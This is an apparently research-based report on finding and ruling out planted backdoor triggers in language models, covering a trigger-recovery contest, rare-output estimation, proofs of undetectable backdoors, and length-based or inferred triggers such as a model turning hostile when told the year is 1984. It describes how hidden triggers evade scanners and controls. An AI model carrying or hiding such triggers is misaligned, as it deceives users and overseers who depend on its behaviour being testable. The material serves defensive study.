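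Other entrants analysed the same model in a similar way and reached different conclusions. Kruger also found many tokens with full stops and the letter O, but dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common, and followed up "October" instead. The two friends saw words about clean energy and the climate, mostly in much later layers, and couldn't explain them. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight analysis was one of three winning approaches. But the ranking only produces lists of tokens, so someone still has to decide which layers and tokens matter.

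After the results came out, Kruger wrote that exaggerating the weight changes would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. The friends' experience makes this doubtful. They rented computers to try this on the large models, exaggerating the changes to all the modified matrices together, and mainly got encyclopedic text in several languages.

The astrophysicist then checked the Game of Life board with input probing. The response disappeared when "Solve this:" preceded the board or when the board used "X" instead of "O". A different board of "O" and "." also produced it. The second large model described the same board as a diamond shape and did not play the game.

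### False positives and what controls can exclude

On 23 March Kruger claimed to have solved all four models. Kruger's evidence was that the three large models normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied after an instruction that differed for each model. For the first model, it was "Current date: October 2025". Kruger knew that the *Sleeper Agents* paper had used the same hostile sentence and triggers based on the year, and took the match as a sign that the organisers had intended this test. Another entrant replied that the challenge was completely solved.

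All of these answers were wrong. Kruger had tested other months of 2025 and October in other years, and none of them worked. Those controls showed that the reply depended on the date, but not that anyone had planted this dependence. In the correction, Kruger attributed the compliance to role-playing by a model trained to follow instructions.

A comparison with the original DeepSeek-V3 might have exposed the mistake. Kruger had made that comparison for another request, which asked for a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. The original model also wrote the program, so Kruger rightly stopped counting it as evidence for the first model. But the post reports no comparison for "I hate you".

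Trying more prompts also produces more false leads. Kruger logged more than 5,000 probes. If an ordinary prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a change that looked like a trigger, that many probes would produce about five false leads. Repeating a promising prompt removes false leads caused by random sampling, but not those caused by a stable quirk of the model.

tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, reported such a quirk. The first large model was asked to write a function that checks a password. It normally compared hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords. When a system message gave the year as 2025, it compared the passwords themselves, which is less secure. The change survived repeated runs, and it disappeared when tushardahiya removed a colon or moved the sentence into the user's message. It was still not the planted trigger. The year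 2026 had no effect, while a system message that read only "Hello." did, so the year was never a convincing explanation. The two versions of the function may have been almost equally likely, in which case a small change in the prompt could decide between them.

Testing another model did prevent one mistake. tushardahiya found a request format that made the second large model answer in a special tool format when the topic was spring or rain, but not autumn or Paris. The pattern looked specific until the same spring prompt also worked on the first large model, so the post described the second model as narrowed down but not solved.

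Even a comparison with the original model can't exclude every false lead. The two friends proposed that the three large models had learned to repeat "ODE", "Secret" and "REF" respectively, and their search found triggers for all three. The search did much worse when they swapped the words between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. But the official answer for the first model was a Game of Life board, not "ODE".

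| Proposed trigger for the first large model | Reported controls | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| "Current date: October 2025" | Other months and years | Wrong |
| "Current year: 2025." before a password task | Repeated runs, other years, small changes in wording and position | Wrong |
| An optimised string that leads to "ODE" | The original model and the other large models | Wrong |
| A board of "O" and "." | Other symbols, added words, another large model | Right |

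The friends' controls could show that a response was specific to one fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning usually has side effects that can be just as specific. For example, when greeted with "Hello Claude", the original Qwen model identified itself as Qwen, while the warm-up model identified itself as Claude, which was not the planted response. A better control, like the one in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, would be a copy of the original model fine-tuned in the same way with normal answers, but only Jane Street could have made a close match.

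Jane Street also listed German text from the third large model as a false positive. Entrants had found other oddities in that model, including endless repetition after the single word "banana". Many of tushardahiya's requests to it stalled before the server had processed any tokens, so the missing output was not evidence of how the model responds to those prompts.

### Sealing the answer in advance

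Without the official answers for the second and third large models, nobody outside Jane Street can tell how close the entrants came. The organisers of a smaller contest in 2026 addressed this problem by fixing the answer before the contest began. They published seven small models derived from SmolLM2-135M-Instruct. One contained a secret trigger, another had a published trigger as a demonstration, and the other five were decoys. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* explains that the organisers had made a cryptographic commitment to the answer, which kept it hidden but prevented them from changing it, and had promised to reveal it on 21 July.

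Entrants had to recover the exact trigger sentence. ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* says that every open-source scanner the organisers had tried rated all seven models clean, and that several ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the poisoned one. This is the organisers' own claim, and the announcement doesn't name the scanners.

The organisers also called the task self-verifying, because the correct sentence sets off the response. But the 2023 challenge showed that strings other than the planted one can set off a response, so checking an entry against the sealed answer is a better test.

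## What a failed search can and cannot show (2022–2026)

Suppose a trigger is one exact sequence of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. Even at 10,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years.

A tester can instead try a random sample of prompts. If a million random prompts never produce the suspicious response, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million such prompts would produce it. If n prompts never produce it, the bound is about 3/n, by the same formula that gives the number of samples needed to extract a memorised passage.

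This bound is far too loose to rule out a rare trigger. A random 20-token prompt has 18 places where a three-token trigger could start, so it contains the trigger with a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. A million such prompts have roughly a 1 in 56 million chance of including it even once, so a poisoned model passes the test almost as often as a clean one.

The bound also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the sample. Someone who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, and the model will then produce the fixed output at the trigger's activation rate, which may be close to 100%.

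### How partial triggers shorten the search

The search becomes much shorter if the model also responds to part of the trigger.

| What is enough to produce the response | Sequences to try | Time at 10,000 prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| All three tokens in order | 10¹⁵ | 3,200 years |
| The first two tokens | 10¹⁰ | 12 days |
| The first token | 10⁵ | 10 seconds |

A trigger of several tokens is easier to find if one of them sometimes produces the response on its own. If it does so 1% of the time, testing that token 299 times gives a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once. Testing every token 299 times takes about 30 million prompts, or 50 minutes. The tester can then keep the token that worked and search for the next one.

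This shortcut doesn't work on every model. Ines2R's Mistral model never gave the hostile reply when two or more of the tag's seven tokens were missing, so a tester would have to guess six correctly at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10³⁰ possible six-token sequences. Adversarial training can also remove the shortcut from models where it once worked.

### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

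Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probability of a response so rare that sampling would almost always miss it. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and fed them random tokens of a certain kind, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare response was one particular token as the model's next output.

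To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs per target, too few for ordinary sampling to help much.

The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the response is more common, then corrects for the alteration:

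estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if input xᵢ produces the response and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the input's probability in the original distribution, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered one. In an invented example, only one input produces the response, and its probability is 1 in a million in the original distribution and 0.5 in the altered one. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the altered distribution are then hits, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is (500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the original probability.

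Wu and Hilton used gradients to find the altered input distribution. One version adjusted the tokens at each position separately. The other moved through possible inputs step by step and could find tokens that work only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which probably respond more to combinations.

If the program never finds an input that produces the response, importance sampling gives an estimate of 0, so it fails when trigger inversion does. The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. Its better version records the model's final activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token. For example, 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations.

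This calculation assumes, as an approximation, that the two parts vary independently. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate, but they remain interested in the second approach because some inputs are impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

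The comparison depends on how one scores an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference rates, which a tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a measure that doesn't need this adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the combination method tended to overestimate.

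Another new method splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of activations reach a first level, 10% of those reach a second, and so on for six levels, the final level has a rate of 1 in a million. The method looks for activations that reach the next level by making small random changes to ones that reached the current level. It did best or tied for best when the measure penalised high and low estimates about equally. The combination method did better when the measure penalised low estimates much more heavily. A safety tester might prefer the combination method, since a low estimate gives false reassurance.

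None of these results shows that the methods can rule out a planted trigger. The models had at most four layers, the input tokens were independent, and the response was a single token. The three-token trigger above is tens of thousands of times rarer than the rarest event in the tests. If the activations for ordinary inputs contain no signal of it, extrapolating from those activations may miss it completely. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour.

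### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that gets a harmless-looking reply can still get a harmful one if it is run again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability that each test prompt produces a given behaviour. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how the model would behave on many more prompts.

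A program first turns each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger n.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a −ln p of 12, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a −ln p of 8. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts thus multiplies −ln p by 2/3, which gives forecasts of 5.33 for 10,000 prompts and 3.56 for 100,000. As probabilities, the four values are about 0.0006%, 0.03%, 0.5% and 2.9%. The tester would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour in 1,000 replies, but it would be a realistic risk for at least one prompt in a larger deployment.

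Jones, Tong and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Their method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power.

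The total risk can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 99%.

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the highest test scores already follow the trend that rarer, higher scores will follow. An exact trigger can violate both assumptions. Suppose a response has a probability of 98% with the trigger and one in a billion without it. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the ten highest scores among 1,000 test prompts will almost certainly not reveal it. A model that also responds to partial triggers is easier to forecast, because some test prompts may contain part of the trigger and make the response more likely.

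Jones, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme cases. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation used, and did not test deliberate changes in what users ask.

### What "undetectable" means

So far, the obstacle has been the number of possible inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can create a different one. The supplier of a classifier with two possible answers has a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to make the classifier give the other answer. The alteration can differ from input to input, so there need not be a single string to find.

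"Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. An algorithm with unlimited time might still succeed, so the proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently.

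| What the detector can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures |
| The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Classifiers built on random Fourier features, a way of turning inputs into randomly chosen waves | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard |
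| The same | Certain random networks with one hidden layer | Finding a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard |

An efficient detector that lacks the key and sees only inputs and outputs can't find even one input on which the original and tampered classifiers differ. Testing through an interface therefore can't guarantee that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is safe. This proof doesn't rule out finding the tampering by inspecting the weights.

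The results for detectors with full access are stronger, but they cover only two simple kinds of model, neither of them a modern language model. They also apply only if the supplier tampers with the random numbers used in training. They therefore don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers by accident, or that the poisoned models in earlier sections were undetectable.

### Checking one input at a time

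Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task for the defender. Instead of searching for a trigger, the defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
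3. The attacker chooses a function f* that gives a different answer for x* but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

To check an input, the defender can train new models on small samples of inputs labelled by the suspect model. If most of the new models give a different answer from the suspect model, the defender rejects the input. This works because small samples rarely contain altered answers. If the fraction of altered answers, ε, is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none.

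With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can succeed depends on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of winning approaches 100% if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. When computing time is limited, defence is still feasible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

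Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can reliably win for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. For decision trees of limited size, which answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can win without learning the function. It only has to check whether the input leads through an unusually long series of questions, which takes about as long as running the tree once.

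The game restricts the attacker by making the trigger random. The planted triggers in earlier sections don't meet this condition, because somebody chose them. The game also doesn't describe a model that learns to misbehave by itself. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction behind their negative result, but find it more plausible that a trained network would be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They add that access to the training process might help a defender in that case. A defence that trains new models is less convincing when the model learned to misbehave by itself, because similar training could have caused the behaviour.

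### Removing a trigger without finding it

A user may only need correct answers, whether or not the model has a trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them.

They illustrate the principle with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To calculate 37 + 25 modulo 100, a user can pick a random number, such as 81, and ask for 37 + 81 and 25 − 81. The answers are 18 and 44, which add up to 62. The program never receives the original question, so an error on that question doesn't matter. The program can also get these random questions wrong, so the user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

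Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods can remove triggers from classifiers and other predictive models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other mathematical functions. The user doesn't need the weights or any assumptions about how the supplier made the model. But the methods rely on the mathematical structure of the correct answers, and nobody knows of a comparable structure for most requests to a chatbot. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

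### Triggers learned from poisoned examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a case closer to the language models in this report. The model must learn from those examples which inputs should set off the response. A defender with the weights and as many correctly labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the same rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, poisoned training can't install it.

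Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the response was "I HATE YOU". Under a simple rule, the number at one secret position decided whether the model should respond. After training on 10,000 examples with the trigger, the poisoned models followed the rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Separate copies trained to recognise the triggers reached 85% to 93%. Under a rule based on a cryptographic problem, both groups stayed around 50%, the level of chance. The poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

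This helps defenders who already have examples of the trigger, for instance after an attack, but not those who still need to find a first example. Kaneko limits the claim to reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists, and notes that an attacker can make representative examples hard to obtain.

### Triggers that a string search leaves out

Even a search through all possible strings would not cover everything a model can respond to. Language models also process token positions, so they have information about the length of an input. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes planted triggers that depend on this length, so a long enough input produces the harmful response without any special word or phrase.

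A trigger that requires a minimum input length would mislead a tester who deletes words to find the smallest sufficient fragment. If the input is barely long enough, deleting any word stops the response, so every word looks necessary. The tester can avoid this mistake by replacing words instead of deleting them, and by asking the same question at several lengths.

A trigger may also be missing from the training data. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the hostile goals of that film's robot. The fine-tuning examples contained neither this trigger nor the hostile behaviour. The model apparently combined the examples with information about the films from its earlier training.

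Searching the fine-tuning data for suspicious phrases would not find "1984" in such a case. Microsoft's scanner would have the same difficulty, because the fine-tuning data has no examples containing the trigger for the model to leak. A tester who knew the subject of the fine-tuning could still guess the year and try it.

### What a clean scan licenses

After a clean scan, a tester can report only on the kinds of trigger tested. The report should specify the length and position of the candidate strings, the inputs that accompanied them, and the responses that would have counted as a hit. For a random sample, it should also give the number of prompts and the resulting bound. Finding no hits in a million prompts from last month's users is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has no triggers. In the Jane Street contest, nobody found the triggers in two models that certainly had them.

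The tester also needs to know how often the scan finds a trigger that is present. One way to measure this is to plant harmless triggers of several kinds in copies of the model and scan the copies. If the scan finds 19 of 20 short trigger phrases but none of 20 trigger topics, a clean result for the original model is evidence against short phrases only. That evidence is weaker if a real attacker would plant phrases differently.

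Suppose 10% of the models a company downloads have a planted trigger, and a scanner raises no false alarms and detects 87% of these models, the share Microsoft's scanner detected in its developers' own test. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model has a trigger from 10% to about 1.4%. If half of the poisoned models have kinds of trigger the scanner can't detect, and it detects 87% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 5.9%.
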